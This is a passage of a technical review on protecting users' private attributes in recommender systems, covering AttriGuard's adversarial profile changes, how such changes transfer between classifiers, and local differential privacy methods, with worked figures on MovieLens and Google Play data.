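| Limit on expected changes | Guess stays the same | Guess switches | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 65% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

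The accuracy at a limit of 1 is 65% rather than 60% because the defence is applied without information about which users the classifier already misjudges, and it makes the guess correct for a quarter of them. The limit applies only to the average number of changes per user. At a limit of 1, a quarter of users have four entries changed and the rest publish their true profiles.

With more than two values, the draw is weighted towards those that need few changes. If three values with equal targets need 0, 2 and 8 changes and the limit is again 1, their probabilities are about 71%, 22% and 7%.

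The target probabilities can also match the share of each value among users who disclose the attribute. In the experiments, this protected users better than equal probabilities, especially at higher limits. Jia and Gong say this is because people with a rare value are less likely to keep an unchanged profile. That explanation is incomplete, because people with a common value are more likely to keep one.

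### The test on Google Play ratings

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on 16,238 users who had each rated at least 10 of 10,000 popular apps in Google's app store. The private attribute was which of 25 cities the user lived in or had lived in. The researchers treated a random 90% of users as people who disclose their city, and trained the defender's and the attackers' classifiers on them. They then tried to infer the city of the other 10%, about 1,600 people. Always guessing the most common city was right 10% of the time.

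Three attackers used ordinary classifiers, and four tried to withstand the defence. The defender used logistic regression and allowed both kinds of change.

| Attacker | Accuracy without defence | Effect of AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 43% | Accuracy fell fastest |
| Random forest | 44% | Still among the most accurate at limits above 3 |
| Neural network | 39% | Fell to about 10% at a limit of 4 |
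| Neural network trained on altered profiles | 39% | Almost the same as the ordinary network |
| Neural network retrained on its own probabilities | 40% | Slightly more accurate than the ordinary network |
| Neural network voting over nearby profiles | 38% | Less accurate than low-rank denoising at limits above 3 |
| Low-rank denoising, then a neural network | 27% | Accuracy fell slowest |

With three to four expected changes, several attackers did worse than the base rate. Accuracy fell by 75% for several of them, including some that adapted to the defence. A fall of that size would take logistic regression from 43% to about 11%. The average user in this data set had rated only 23 apps, so four changes were equivalent to 17% of a profile, more than the 1% to 10% that most experiments with dummy films added.

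As the limit grew, low-rank denoising was harder to mislead than every other attack except the random forest. The attacker approximates the matrix of ratings with a limited set of patterns, much as a recommender does, and discards what does not fit. This removes some of the dummy ratings but also some of the real evidence, which is why the attack reached only 27% accuracy without a defence. Its accuracy also approached the base rate as the limit grew.

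Voting over nearby profiles was a limited test of AttriGuard. The attacker classifies 100 random variations of a profile and takes the most common answer. Each variation changed an entry by at most 0.05, because larger changes made the attack much less accurate even without a defence. One star is 0.2 on this scale, and AttriGuard can change an entry by as much as 1, so the variations were too small to undo its changes.

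Of the three policies, letting users both add ratings and change existing ones protected them best, followed by only adding ratings and then only changing them. Users had rated just 0.23% of the apps on average, so there were far more ratings to add than to change. In 2024, Escobedo and colleagues found instead that removing films protected users and adding them made the leak worse. Their attacker trained on altered profiles, whereas Jia and Gong compared the policies against a network trained on unaltered ones.

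AttriGuard limits the number of changed entries rather than the loss in recommendation quality, because including the recommender in the optimisation would make it intractable. Jia and Gong tested whether the number of changed entries was a good substitute, using a matrix factorisation recommender. Defences that changed more entries usually reduced precision more, and AttriGuard reduced it less than BlurMe and a form of local differential privacy did at similar protection. But one older method changed more entries than BlurMe and reduced precision less, because the items it added were closer to the users' tastes.

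### Why a change made for one classifier misleads another

The defender never sees the attacker's classifier, so AttriGuard looks for a change that misleads the defender's own classifier and relies on transfer, the tendency of such a change to mislead other classifiers too. Both classifiers are trained on data from similar people, so they tend to associate the same items with the same attribute values.

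In the toy example, suppose the attacker trains a separate classifier and gets weights of +1.0 for the war film, +0.9 for the action film, −0.7 for the romance, −0.8 for the family film and 0 for the comedy. These differ from the defender's weights, but the man's original profile still scores 1.9. After the three changes it scores −0.7, so the attacker's classifier also outputs "female".

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, put this into a formula. A classifier's gradient lists how sensitive its error is to each entry. For small changes, the damage to the attacker's classifier is approximately

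size of the change × length of the attacker's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

The change works as well as one built for the attacker's classifier if the gradients point in the same direction (a cosine of 1), and has no effect if they are at right angles (a cosine of 0). For a linear classifier, the gradient's direction depends only on the weights. The cosine in the toy example is 0.98.

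Their experiments support giving the defender a simple classifier. Classifiers with a strong penalty on large weights usually produced changes that transferred better, because their gradients depend less on chance features of the training data. On images of handwritten digits, changes built from only a fifth of the training data transferred about as well as those built from all of it. With a limit of 4, AttriGuard kept the neural network's accuracy below 15% even when attacker and defender had no training users in common, compared with about 10% when they trained on the same users.

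The same study helps to explain why the random forest was hard to mislead. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which checks only some of the entries. In a test on Android malware, the researchers added a few features to sparse records, much as a defence adds dummy items to a profile. Random forests resisted these changes far better than changes to nearly every pixel in an image of a digit, because a few altered entries are unlikely to affect all the trees. A defender cannot counter this by using a random forest as AttriGuard's own classifier, because AttriGuard's search needs slopes and decision trees have none.

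Searching for the smallest change also makes that change less likely to transfer to other classifiers. The search stops as soon as the defender's classifier changes its prediction, which can leave the profile so close to the boundary that a slightly different classifier still makes the original prediction. Demontis and colleagues note that changes which mislead a classifier with high confidence transfer better but alter more of the input. Jia and Gong (2019), in *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples*, therefore suggest making larger changes or building them against several classifiers at once.

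Attributes with many values present a further difficulty. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of image recognition, reports that changes meant only to cause an error transfer easily between similar classifiers, but changes meant to produce a particular answer often produce a different one. A profile altered to suggest Chicago might therefore suggest Boston to the attacker. The user's real city would still be hidden, but the attacker's answers would no longer follow the probabilities calculated in Phase II. This difficulty does not arise for attributes with only two values, because any error produces the intended answer.

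Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that changes built to mislead one classifier transfer to others less dependably than AttriGuard's results alone would indicate. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) finds that transfer depends on which two classifiers are involved, and that a classifier which resists changes built for one model may not resist those built for another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that changes transfer better from robust classifiers to ordinary ones than the other way round. This would be a reason for the defender to use a robust classifier, although both studies used images rather than ratings.

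*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) used tables of financial, medical and web data, which are closer to profiles. Changes designed to mislead large pretrained models for tables also misled random forests and, to a lesser extent, neural networks. A defender might use such a model to mislead the attacker that best resisted AttriGuard. However, the models in the study accept at most 500 columns, so a catalogue of 10,000 apps would first have to be condensed.

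A defender who has the attacker's model does not need a change that transfers from another model. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter photographs so that an AI model refuses questions about the owner's private attributes. One model answered 94% of such questions before the photographs were altered and 14% afterwards. The method computes each change from the model's internals, which a user rarely has when the attacker is a company or a data broker.

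### Detection, several attributes and growing profiles

Jia and Gong tried only one way of detecting the changes, low-rank denoising, and acknowledge that an attacker might find a better one. The changes may leave clues, such as five-star ratings for apps that do not fit the rest of the profile, or a profile that lies just across a classifier's boundary. They also expect attackers to adopt more robust classifiers as these improve. They speculate that large enough changes would still mislead such classifiers, but would harm recommendations more.

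Tests by a method's own designers may not be enough to show how well it works, as a related defence illustrates. *MemGuard* (2019), on which Jia also worked, applies the same idea to membership inference, in which an attacker tries to learn whether a person's record was in a model's training data. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) tested MemGuard again with other attacks. It lowered their accuracy by only 12% on one data set and 5% on another, leaving them right 69% and 74% of the time. These figures do not apply to AttriGuard, which has a different task, but its designers also chose the attackers it was tested against.

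A defender can protect several attributes at once by treating each combination as one value. Two genders and 25 cities make 50 combinations, and Phase I must find a change for each. Protecting the attributes separately is riskier because an attacker can use one to infer another. Jia and Gong suggest choosing a target distribution that reflects how the attributes occur together, but they tested only the city attribute.

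They also assume that a user publishes a profile once, whereas real profiles grow. Goethals, Matz and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization*, measured how quickly a small change stops working. They used the Facebook likes of volunteers in the United States and looked at users who scored in the top 5% for a trait, a typical threshold for targeted advertising. To bring a user below the threshold, they had to hide between two and eight likes on average, depending on the trait.

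The researchers set aside half of each user's likes, calculated which of the remaining likes to hide, and then gradually restored the half they had set aside. Among users whom the classifier had targeted as male, 57.6% were still protected after their likes grew by 10%, but only 21.5% were after their likes doubled. Aiming for a lower score at the start delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Hiding every like on the same topics, including later ones, kept 86.6% protected after their likes doubled. In one example, this meant hiding 16 of a user's 88 likes at the start instead of two.

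AttriGuard could recalculate its changes as a profile grows, but each new version would give the attacker more information. If an app appears in one version and disappears from the next, it was probably a dummy. Keeping the old changes avoids giving this clue, but new ratings may then outweigh them.

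## What local differential privacy promises, and how a profile is randomised

How well dummy items and AttriGuard protect a user depends on how the attacker's classifier works, so a better classifier may undo the protection. Local differential privacy (LDP) limits how much any classifier, including one not yet built, can learn from the profile a user sends. A program on the user's device randomly changes the profile before sending it, with probabilities set by a fixed rule. The strength of the limit depends on the privacy budget, ε, and on how much of the profile that budget covers. Many published recommenders set a separate budget for each film, from which one can tell very little about how well the user as a whole is protected.

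### The definition

Let x be a user's true data, M the random procedure and y the report that the server receives. As Pinzón, ElSalamouny and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the True Distribution of Data Collected with Randomized Response*, define it, M satisfies ε-LDP if

Pr(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(x′) = y)

for every report y and every two possible inputs x and x′. In words, no true input is more than e^ε times as likely as any other to produce the report that the server sees. At ε = 0 the report has nothing to do with the data. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 1.11, at ε = 1 it is 2.72 and at ε = 5 it is 148.

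The condition applies to every pair of inputs. If x is a whole profile, one such pair is the profile of a user who has watched nothing and the profile of a user who has watched the entire catalogue. The server may know the procedure and ε, because only the random draws need to stay secret.

Banerjee, Hegde and Massoulié (2012), in *The Price of Privacy in Untrusted Recommendation Engines*, state two general properties. The first is post-processing, which means that no calculation on a report can weaken the guarantee. If a service computes a user's embedding and recommendations from the report and other people's data, the guarantee covers them too. The second is composition, which means that if a device sends several reports on the same data, their privacy budgets add up.

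### With and without a trusted server

Differential privacy was originally designed for a trusted server, which collects everyone's true data and adds noise only to what it publishes. Curmei, Krichene and colleagues describe such a recommender in *Private Matrix Factorization with Public Item Features* (2023). The server limits how much any one user can influence the film embeddings, adds noise to the sums from which it computes them, and publishes the result. Each user's device then uses the published film embeddings to compute that user's own embedding and recommendations.

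The guarantee requires the published embeddings to be almost equally likely under any two user–item matrices that differ in one user's row. This protects a user even if all the other users pool their data against them, but the server still works with the true ratings. LDP also protects the user from the server, because the true profile never leaves the device.

This reduces accuracy, because every user's report carries its own noise under LDP, whereas a trusted server adds noise once to a sum over thousands of users. Values of ε are also hard to compare between the two settings. Parsarad and Wagner (2025), in *Privacy-Utility-Bias Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Recommender Systems*, warn that the same ε does not necessarily mean the same protection when one system randomises profiles and another adds noise during training. Guarantees for training usually include a second number, δ, a small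 allowance added to the right-hand side of the inequality.

### Randomised response on a yes-or-no profile

The simplest way to satisfy the definition is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, before the definition existed. He wanted to get honest answers to survey questions that people tend to evade. Each respondent tells the truth with a known probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer, so a "yes" never proves that the true answer is yes.

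For one yes-or-no entry, such as whether the user watched a film, the device reports the true value with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite value with probability q = 1 − p. A "yes" then has probability p if the user watched the film and q if not. The ratio p/q is exactly e^ε, so the entry satisfies ε-LDP. The device tells the truth 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 73.1% at ε = 1, 95.3% at ε = 3 and 99.3% at ε = 5.

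To randomise a whole profile, the device repeats this draw for every film in the catalogue, including those the user has not watched. The invented man from the earlier example watched the war film, the action film and the comedy, but not the romance or the family film. At ε = 1 per film, his report contains 1.3 wrong entries on average and matches his true profile 21% of the time.

The server can correct totals, though not any one person's report. If a share θ of users watched a film, the share that reports it will be about q + (p − q)θ. Pinzón and colleagues give the standard correction, which subtracts q from the reported share and divides by p − q. The average film in MovieLens-1M has about 293 viewers among 6,040 users. At ε = 1, about 1,760 users would report it, and the correction would estimate the 293 with a typical error of 75. For a film with ten viewers, the same error would be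 much larger than the count, and the estimate would often be negative.

### Noise on rating values

When the record holds star ratings, a device can instead add noise to each rating, usually drawn from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The distribution's scale, which is also the average size of the noise, is the range of possible ratings divided by ε. Ratings from 1 to 5 have a range of 4, so at ε = 1 the noise moves a rating by four stars on average, and more than 60% of the noisy ratings fall below 1 or above 5.

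In *Private and Utility Enhanced Recommendations with Local Differential Privacy* (2021), Neera, Chen and colleagues avoided these impossible ratings with the bounded Laplace mechanism, which redraws the noise until the result lies on the rating scale. Redrawing can break the privacy guarantee, because the chance of landing on the scale depends on the true rating. They proved that the guarantee still holds if the noise's scale parameter is at least the full rating range divided by ε. With a range of 4 and ε = 1, a five-star rating becomes 3.3 on average and a one-star rating becomes 2.7. The server then estimates the shape of the noise while it fits the recommender, which does not weaken the guarantee because it is post-processing.

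However, this hides only how much a user liked each film. The server still receives one noisy rating for every film the user rated and nothing for the others, which reveals which films the user rated. Neera and colleagues acknowledge this but leave it to future work, because hiding the list would make the data even less useful. Strucks's attack on MovieLens inferred gender just as well without the rating values, so adding noise to them cannot stop it, however small ε is.

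A device could hide which films a user has rated by treating "not rated" as a sixth answer. Randomised response also works with K possible answers. The device reports the true one with probability e^ε / (e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With six answers and ε = 1, it reports the true answer 35% of the time. For a user who had rated 165 films in a catalogue of 3,416, the device would send about 2,100 invented ratings and only 58 correct ones.

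### What the guarantee implies for a private attribute

The definition limits what a report reveals about the profile, not about gender or city. The limit for an attribute follows in two steps. Suppose that the whole profile has a budget of ε. The probability that a man sends report y is an average over all the profiles men have:

Pr(y | man) = Σ Pr(x | man) · Pr(M(x) = y).

The formula for women averages the same probabilities Pr(M(x) = y) with different weights. Any two of these probabilities differ by at most a factor of e^ε, so the two averages do too.

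By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds after seeing the report are the earlier odds multiplied by Pr(y | man) / Pr(y | woman). The report can therefore raise or lower the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. If half of the users are men, the odds start at 1 to 1 and reach at most e^ε to 1, which limits the attacker's accuracy to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, cite the same limit in a form that includes δ. The last column of the table applies it to MovieLens-1M, where 71.7% of users are men.

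| ε for the whole profile | Largest change in the odds | Highest accuracy, half men | Highest accuracy, 71.7% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.11 | 52.5% | 71.7% |
| 1 | × 2.72 | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 3 | × 20 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 5 | × 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 10 | × 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.995% |

The two columns differ only at ε = 0.1, where the attacker does best by ignoring the report and always answering "male". This strategy is best for any ε below 0.93, because the report is then too weak to make "female" the better guess for anyone. Balanced accuracy cannot exceed the value in the "half men" column, whatever the base rate.

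These limits are averages over all users, and the attacker can be more certain about some users than others. At ε = 1 on MovieLens, a report can raise the probability that a particular user is a man from 71.7% to at most 87%. For a rare attribute, even a fairly large ε leaves the attacker with much doubt. If one person in 10,000 has a certain illness, a report with ε = 3 can raise the probability that a particular user has it to at most 0.2%.

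The limit applies to any attacker who sees only the report, whatever classifier or computing power they use, and even if they know the defence or trained on randomised profiles. None of the methods that add dummy items offers this guarantee. The limit does not cover what an attacker could learn from ratings the user uploaded earlier, data from another company or the user's clicks on the resulting recommendations.

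The derivation also assumes that the noise depends on the profile alone. Müllner, Kowald and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy*, randomise only the films most typical of the user's gender. The limit does not apply to their method, because which films receive noise depends partly on the user's gender.

At ε = 3, local differential privacy limits an attacker's balanced accuracy to 95.3%. Logistic regression reaches only about 80% on unaltered MovieLens profiles, so this limit rules out no attack known to work on these data. The limit drops below 80% only when ε for the whole profile is less than about 1.4.

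### Why few recommenders protect the whole profile

A privacy budget that small leaves the server very little data to learn from. Banerjee and colleagues show that a report under ε-LDP carries at most 1.44 × ε bits of information about the user's data. Recording which 165 of 3,416 films someone has watched takes about 950 bits, so at ε = 1 the server receives less than 0.2% of the information in the profile.

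Banerjee and colleagues therefore designed a system that does not need profiles. The server sends each user two films chosen at random, and the user's device answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the user liked both. The device applies randomised response to this single answer, so ε covers everything the user has rated. The server uses the answers from many users to group films that belong together and publishes the groups, and each user's device chooses recommendations from them. However, the system needs far more users, because most people have not seen both films and their answers carry little information.

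In most other LDP recommenders, as in the usual design, the server receives a profile for every user and trains on it. These recommenders apply ε to each film or rating separately to leave enough information in the profiles.

### What a budget per film allows

When ε applies to each film separately, two profiles are easier to tell apart the more entries they differ in. Suppose a woman watched only the romance and the family film, so that her profile is the exact opposite of the invented man's. At ε = 1 per film, his report matches his profile 21% of the time, and hers matches his profile 0.14% of the time. The ratio is e⁵, or about 148, because the profiles differ in five entries and each contributes a factor of e. An attacker who had to decide which of them sent a report would be right 88% of the time, compared with 73% from a single entry.

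If two profiles differ in d films, the budget that separates them is d × ε. At ε = 1 per film, the definition allows one of two profiles that differ in 100 films to be e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other to produce the report, a number with 44 digits. Curmei and colleagues call protection at the level of single ratings much weaker because the risk compounds with the number of ratings.

The sum is a worst-case bound, and the actual leak can be smaller. Consider an attacker who knows the two profiles and picks the one that matches the report on more of the 100 films. At ε = 1 per film, this attacker picks the wrong profile less than once in a million tries. At ε = 0.1 per film, the total budget of 10 would allow an accuracy of 99.995%, but the attacker is right only about 69% of the time. A per-film budget therefore gives no useful limit on the leak even where the noise does protect people, so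 measuring the protection requires running attacks.

An attacker who wants the user's gender does not need to identify the profile. Jayawardana, Ulukus and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency Triad*, study how much the randomised value of one attribute reveals about another that correlates with it. Their formula can be applied to a film that 40% of men and 10% of women have watched:

| ε per film | Men who report the film | Women who report it | Ratio |
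|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 48.0% | 1.03 |
| 1 | 45.4% | 31.5% | 1.44 |
| 3 | 40.9% | 13.8% | 2.97 |
| 5 | 40.1% | 10.5% | 3.81 |
| No noise | 40.0% | 10.0% | 4.00 |

One film reveals less about gender than ε allows, and the ratio can never exceed 4, its value in the unaltered data. But at ε = 5 the ratio is almost 4, so the noise hides almost nothing. At ε = 1 a single film is weak evidence, but the attacker combines many. If the choices of 20 such films were independent among men and among women, a report containing all 20 would multiply the odds by about 1,500.

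Jayawardana and colleagues estimate the total leak by adding up these leaks over all the correlated entries. The sum is a safe upper limit only if the entries are independent of one another once the attribute is known. For example, if men tend to watch both of two films or neither, and women tend to watch exactly one, the pair can reveal something about a user's gender even when neither film does so alone.

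### The numbers for MovieLens-1M

The size of the catalogue determines what randomised response does to a profile. *S2-CAR* (2026) uses a common version of MovieLens-1M that leaves out films with fewer than five ratings. It has 3,416 films, and the average user has rated 165.5 of them. That leaves about 3,250 films that the user has not rated, and each of them can enter the report by mistake. For the average user, the expected numbers are:

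| ε per film | True films kept | False films added | Share of the report that is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87 | 1,544 | 5% |
| 1 | 121 | 874 | 12% |
| 3 | 158 | 154 | 51% |
| 5 | 164 | 22 | 88% |

At ε = 1 the device correctly reports whether the user rated a film for 73% of films, but the user rated only one in eight of the films that the report lists as rated. There are about 20 unrated films for every rated one, so even a modest error rate produces more false entries than true ones. The report is also six times as long as the real profile. By comparison, BlurMe's largest setting added about 17 films to an average profile.

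At ε = 5 the report looks much like the real profile, so a recommender could learn from it almost as usual, and so could an attacker. Two users with no films in common differ in about 331 entries, which gives a total privacy budget of 331 × 5 = 1,655 between them. The formal guarantee is therefore meaningless at the settings that leave a profile useful.

To give the whole profile a meaningful guarantee, such as a total budget of 1, the device would have to divide that budget among 3,416 films, leaving about 0.0003 for each. It would then report each film truthfully 50.007% of the time, barely more often than by chance.

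### Budgets also add up over time

A streaming service collects profiles repeatedly, and the privacy budgets add up. If a device sends a newly randomised profile every month with a whole-profile budget of 1, the total after a year is 12, and the limit on an attacker's accuracy for a balanced attribute rises from 73.1% to more than 99.99%. With a monthly budget of 0.1, the total is 1.2 and the limit is 77%. The larger total reflects a real risk, because an attacker can average repeated answers about the same film until the noise cancels out.

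A device can slow this down by drawing the noise for each film once and sending the same answer every time. Pinzón and colleagues mention several protocols for repeated collection, including RAPPOR, which Google built to gather statistics from its Chrome browser. Such a protocol works better for a browser setting that rarely changes than for a viewing history that grows every week. When a user watches a new film, the device has to draw a new answer for it, and a change in the report gives a clue about the user's viewing.

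### What to check in an "LDP recommender"

A value of ε alone is little help in judging a product's privacy. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, which NIST published in final form in March 2025, covers how to judge such claims. To judge a recommender, one mainly needs to know what ε protects, whether the noise is applied to unrated items, and what the total budget is.

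The protected unit may be a rating value, an entry in the profile or the whole profile. Kulynych and colleagues stress that a meaningful guarantee has to cover all the data that contain information about the person or secret. Information about gender is spread across the profile, so only a budget for the whole profile directly limits how well an attacker can infer it. In the 2026 study by Müllner and colleagues, the attacker still reached a balanced accuracy of 71.8% with ε = 0.1 for each rating. The same ε for the whole profile would have limited it to 52.5%.

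Randomising every unrated item makes the data much larger. To save computing time, *The Impact of Differential Privacy on Recommendation Accuracy and Popularity Bias* (Müllner, Lex and colleagues, 2024) gives the correct formula for randomised response but applies it to only one randomly chosen unrated item for each rated one. With the MovieLens numbers above and ε = 1, this adds about 45 false films to the report instead of 874. A film that the user rated appears in the report with a probability of 73%, and any given film that they did not rate appears with a probability of 1.4%. The first probability is 53 times the second, although ε = 1 permits a ratio of at most 2.72.

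The 2026 method has a similar gap. It replaces some of the user's ratings with random ratings of films they have not rated, so the report contains as many ratings as the profile. If it randomises every rating at ε = 0.1, a rated film has a 52.5% chance of staying in the report, and a given unrated film has about a 2% chance of appearing in it. The ratio between these probabilities is 24, while local differential privacy at ε = 0.1 allows at most 1.11.

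Parsarad and Wagner give the same formula as the 2024 study, including a probability for unrated items, but then write that "only positive feedback is perturbed". If the program worked this way, it could remove films from a profile but never add them. Every film in the reported profile would then be genuine, and no finite value of ε would describe the protection.

| Method | What ε covers | Noise on unrated items | Budget for the whole profile |
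|---|---|---|---|
| Neera and colleagues | The value of one rating | None | No finite value |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2024 | One item | One unrated item for each rated item | No finite value |
| Müllner and colleagues, 2026 | One rating | Some appear as replacements | No finite value |
| Randomised response on every item | One item | All | ε × number of items |
| Banerjee and colleagues | One answer based on the whole profile | Covered by the answer | ε |

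The first three methods have no finite total because some reports are possible for one user and impossible for another. Under the 2024 method, for example, a user with 20 films cannot report more than 40, so a report of 100 films cannot have come from that user. The length of the report therefore reveals something about the length of the profile, whatever the value of ε.

Where the total ε is finite, it also has to include every report the device will send. A product that applies ε = 1 to each of 3,416 films and uploads a new version every month reaches a total of 40,992 in a year. For the guarantee alone to keep an attacker's accuracy below the 80% already possible on MovieLens, the total would have to be less than 1.4.

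## What local noise costs in recommendation accuracy

At ε = 1 per film, a device reports the correct entry for 73% of films. A recommender learns mainly from which films the same people watch, so both entries of a pair must be correct, which happens only 53% of the time. The matrix is also sparse, so most users have watched neither film of a given pair, and their false entries far outnumber the true entries from the few who watched both.

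The average film in MovieLens-1M has 293 viewers among the 6,040 users. Two unrelated films with audiences of this size would share about 14 viewers by chance. This example assumes that two related films share 60. Jaccard similarity, a common measure of how closely two items are related, is the number of users who watched both divided by the number who watched at least one. The table shows what reaches the server at ε = 1.

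| | Watched both | Report both, on average | True similarity | Reported similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related films | 60 | 523 | 11.4% | 17.4% |
| Unrelated films | 14 | 513 | 2.4% | 17.1% |

Of the 523 users who report both related films, about 399 watched neither and only 32 watched both. A recommender that does not correct the reports for noise can hardly distinguish the two pairs.

### Correcting the counts

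The server can correct the counts for pairs of films much as it corrects the totals for single films. If *m* of *N* users report both films, and *a* and *b* users report each one, the estimated number who watched both is

(m − q(a + b) + q²N) / (p − q)²,

where p and q are again the probabilities that the device reports a watched film and an unwatched one. For the related films, this gives (523 − 0.269 × 3,520 + 0.0723 × 6,040) / 0.2136, or about 60.

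The estimate is right on average, but dividing by 0.2136 also makes chance fluctuations almost five times as large. Having more users reduces the relative error, because the true counts grow in proportion to the number of users, while the typical error grows only with its square root. The next table varies the number of users and keeps the shares of viewers the same.

| Users | Watched both, related | Watched both, unrelated | Typical error of the estimate |
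|---|---|---|---|
| 871 | 9 | 2 | 29 |
| 6,040 | 60 | 14 | 75 |
| 74,529 | 740 | 175 | 264 |

The correction can usually separate the two pairs with 74,529 users, but with 871 the error is several times the difference between them. Halving the privacy budget ε from 1 to 0.5 requires about 17 times as many users for the same relative precision.

### A recommender built on corrected counts

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DPLCF*, built a recommender around this correction. The name stands for "differentially private local collaborative filtering", and the method has three steps:

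1. Each device flips the entries of the user's profile at random and uploads the result once.
2. For each pair of items, the server counts how many users report both, only one or neither. It corrects these counts, computes the Jaccard similarities and sends every device a list of each item's closest neighbours.
3. The device scores a new item by adding up its similarity to those of its neighbours that the user really chose.

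The third step uses the user's true history, which never leaves the device, so the noise affects only the similarities, which are computed from all users' data.

The researchers tested the method on the app use of 871 people and on a large MovieLens data set with 74,529 users. They hid the last item each user had chosen and ranked it against 99 random items that the user had not chosen. This is much easier than ranking a whole catalogue, so the scores are not comparable with the NDCG@10 values for BlurMe or PerBlur. A random order would score about 0.05. These are the results at ε = 1:

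| Similarities computed from | NDCG@10, apps | NDCG@10, films |
|---|---|---|
| True profiles | 0.638 | 0.566 |
| Symmetric flips, no correction | 0.375 | 0.447 |
| Symmetric flips, corrected | 0.267 | 0.487 |
| Asymmetric flips, no correction | 0.401 | 0.456 |
| Asymmetric flips, corrected | 0.408 | 0.445 |

Symmetric flipping is ordinary randomised response. On the film data, the correction reduced the loss in accuracy from 21% to 14%. On the app data, it increased the loss from 41% to 58%, which is expected with so few users.

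The best score on the app data comes from asymmetric flipping, which keeps every item the user chose and adds each of the others with a probability of e^(−ε), or 37% at ε = 1. Gao and colleagues state that this method also satisfies local differential privacy, but they check only the case where an item appears in the report. An item missing from the report is certainly one the user did not choose, so the method does not satisfy it for any finite ε.

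The benefit of the correction also depends on how many neighbours the device uses. The film results above use 20 neighbours per item. With 50, the uncorrected symmetric version rose to 0.475, while the corrected one stayed at 0.486. Averaging over more neighbours therefore achieved most of the correction's original gain, but required more computation on the device.

Popularity may explain why the uncorrected versions did so well. Without a correction, the similarity between two items depends mostly on how many users report each one, so popular items get high scores. A popular film will often rank above 99 random ones, whatever the user's taste. The study does not include a recommender that ranks items by popularity alone, so it is unclear how much of the remaining accuracy comes from personalisation.

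Gao and colleagues varied the privacy budget only on the app data, from 0.5 to 1. Their method kept its lead on most measures, but its hit rate fell at 0.5. Hit rate is the share of users whose hidden app appeared in the top ten recommendations. At that budget, a report made with asymmetric flips lists on average about 1,040 of the 1,682 apps.

The false entries also slow training. Symmetric flipping at ε = 1 turns the 18.8 million interactions in the film data into about 208 million. The researchers tried to train two ordinary factorisation models on the randomised film data but gave up on reporting results. Uploads also grow, because each device must send an answer for every item in the catalogue. *Communication-Efficient Publication of Sparse Vectors under Differential Privacy* (2025) describes a compressed form of randomised response that sends far less data. But in a test on 1,000 pairs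 of MovieLens users, it needed a larger privacy budget to estimate the number of shared films equally well.

### Modelling the noise on star ratings

The bounded Laplace method of Neera and colleagues needs a different kind of correction because it adds noise to star ratings instead of flipping entries. The server treats each noisy rating it receives as the sum of a true rating, which matrix factorisation can predict, and noise. It models the noise as a Gaussian mixture, a blend of several bell curves centred at zero with different widths. Narrow curves represent small changes to ratings, and wide curves represent large ones.

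The server does not know which curve the noise on a given rating came from, so it alternates between two steps. In the first, it takes the current predictions and calculates, for each rating, the probability that its noise came from each curve. In the second, it updates the curves' widths and shares, and then refits the embeddings so as to minimise

Σ w_ij (r_ij − u_i · v_j)²,

where r_ij is user i's noisy rating of film j, u_i and v_j are their embeddings, and w_ij is the weight of the rating. The weight is the sum, over all the curves, of the probability from the first step divided by twice the curve's squared width. The server repeats both steps until the embeddings stop changing.

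Suppose two curves have equal shares and widths (standard deviations) of 0.5 and 2 stars. A rating 0.2 stars from its prediction has a 79% chance of belonging to the narrow curve and gets a weight of 1.60. A rating 2 stars away almost certainly belongs to the wide curve and gets a weight of 0.13, about a twelfth of the first rating's weight.

This limits the damage from the noisiest ratings, but it cannot undo the shift towards the middle of the scale caused by redrawing values that fall outside it. At ε = 1, this shift shrinks the average gap between five-star and one-star ratings from four stars to about two thirds of a star. Curves centred at zero do not represent this shift.

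*Local Differentially Private Matrix Factorization with MoG for Recommendations* (Neera, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compares the method with an older one that adds ordinary Laplace noise and moves any rating that falls outside the scale to the nearest end. The tests used film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester, and the 2021 version added data from Libimseti, a Czech dating site. The table shows how much lower the method's RMSE was than the older method's.

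| Data set | Users | Items | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 943 | 1,682 | 21% | 16% |
| Jester | 73,421 | 100 | 35% | 28% |
| Libimseti | 135,359 | 168,791 | 37% | 29% |

The gain was largest where the noise was strongest. Separate tests on MovieLens and Jester showed that redrawing the noise and modelling it each reduced the error. At every privacy budget from 0.1 to 1.6, the method also had a lower error than a system in which devices and the server exchange updates many times.

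These percentages compare one noisy system with another, so they do not measure how much adding noise reduces accuracy. The researchers also wrongly conclude from their method's larger gain on Jester that it helps most when data are sparse. Jester was the denser dataset, with users having rated about 27% of the jokes, compared with 6% of the films on MovieLens.

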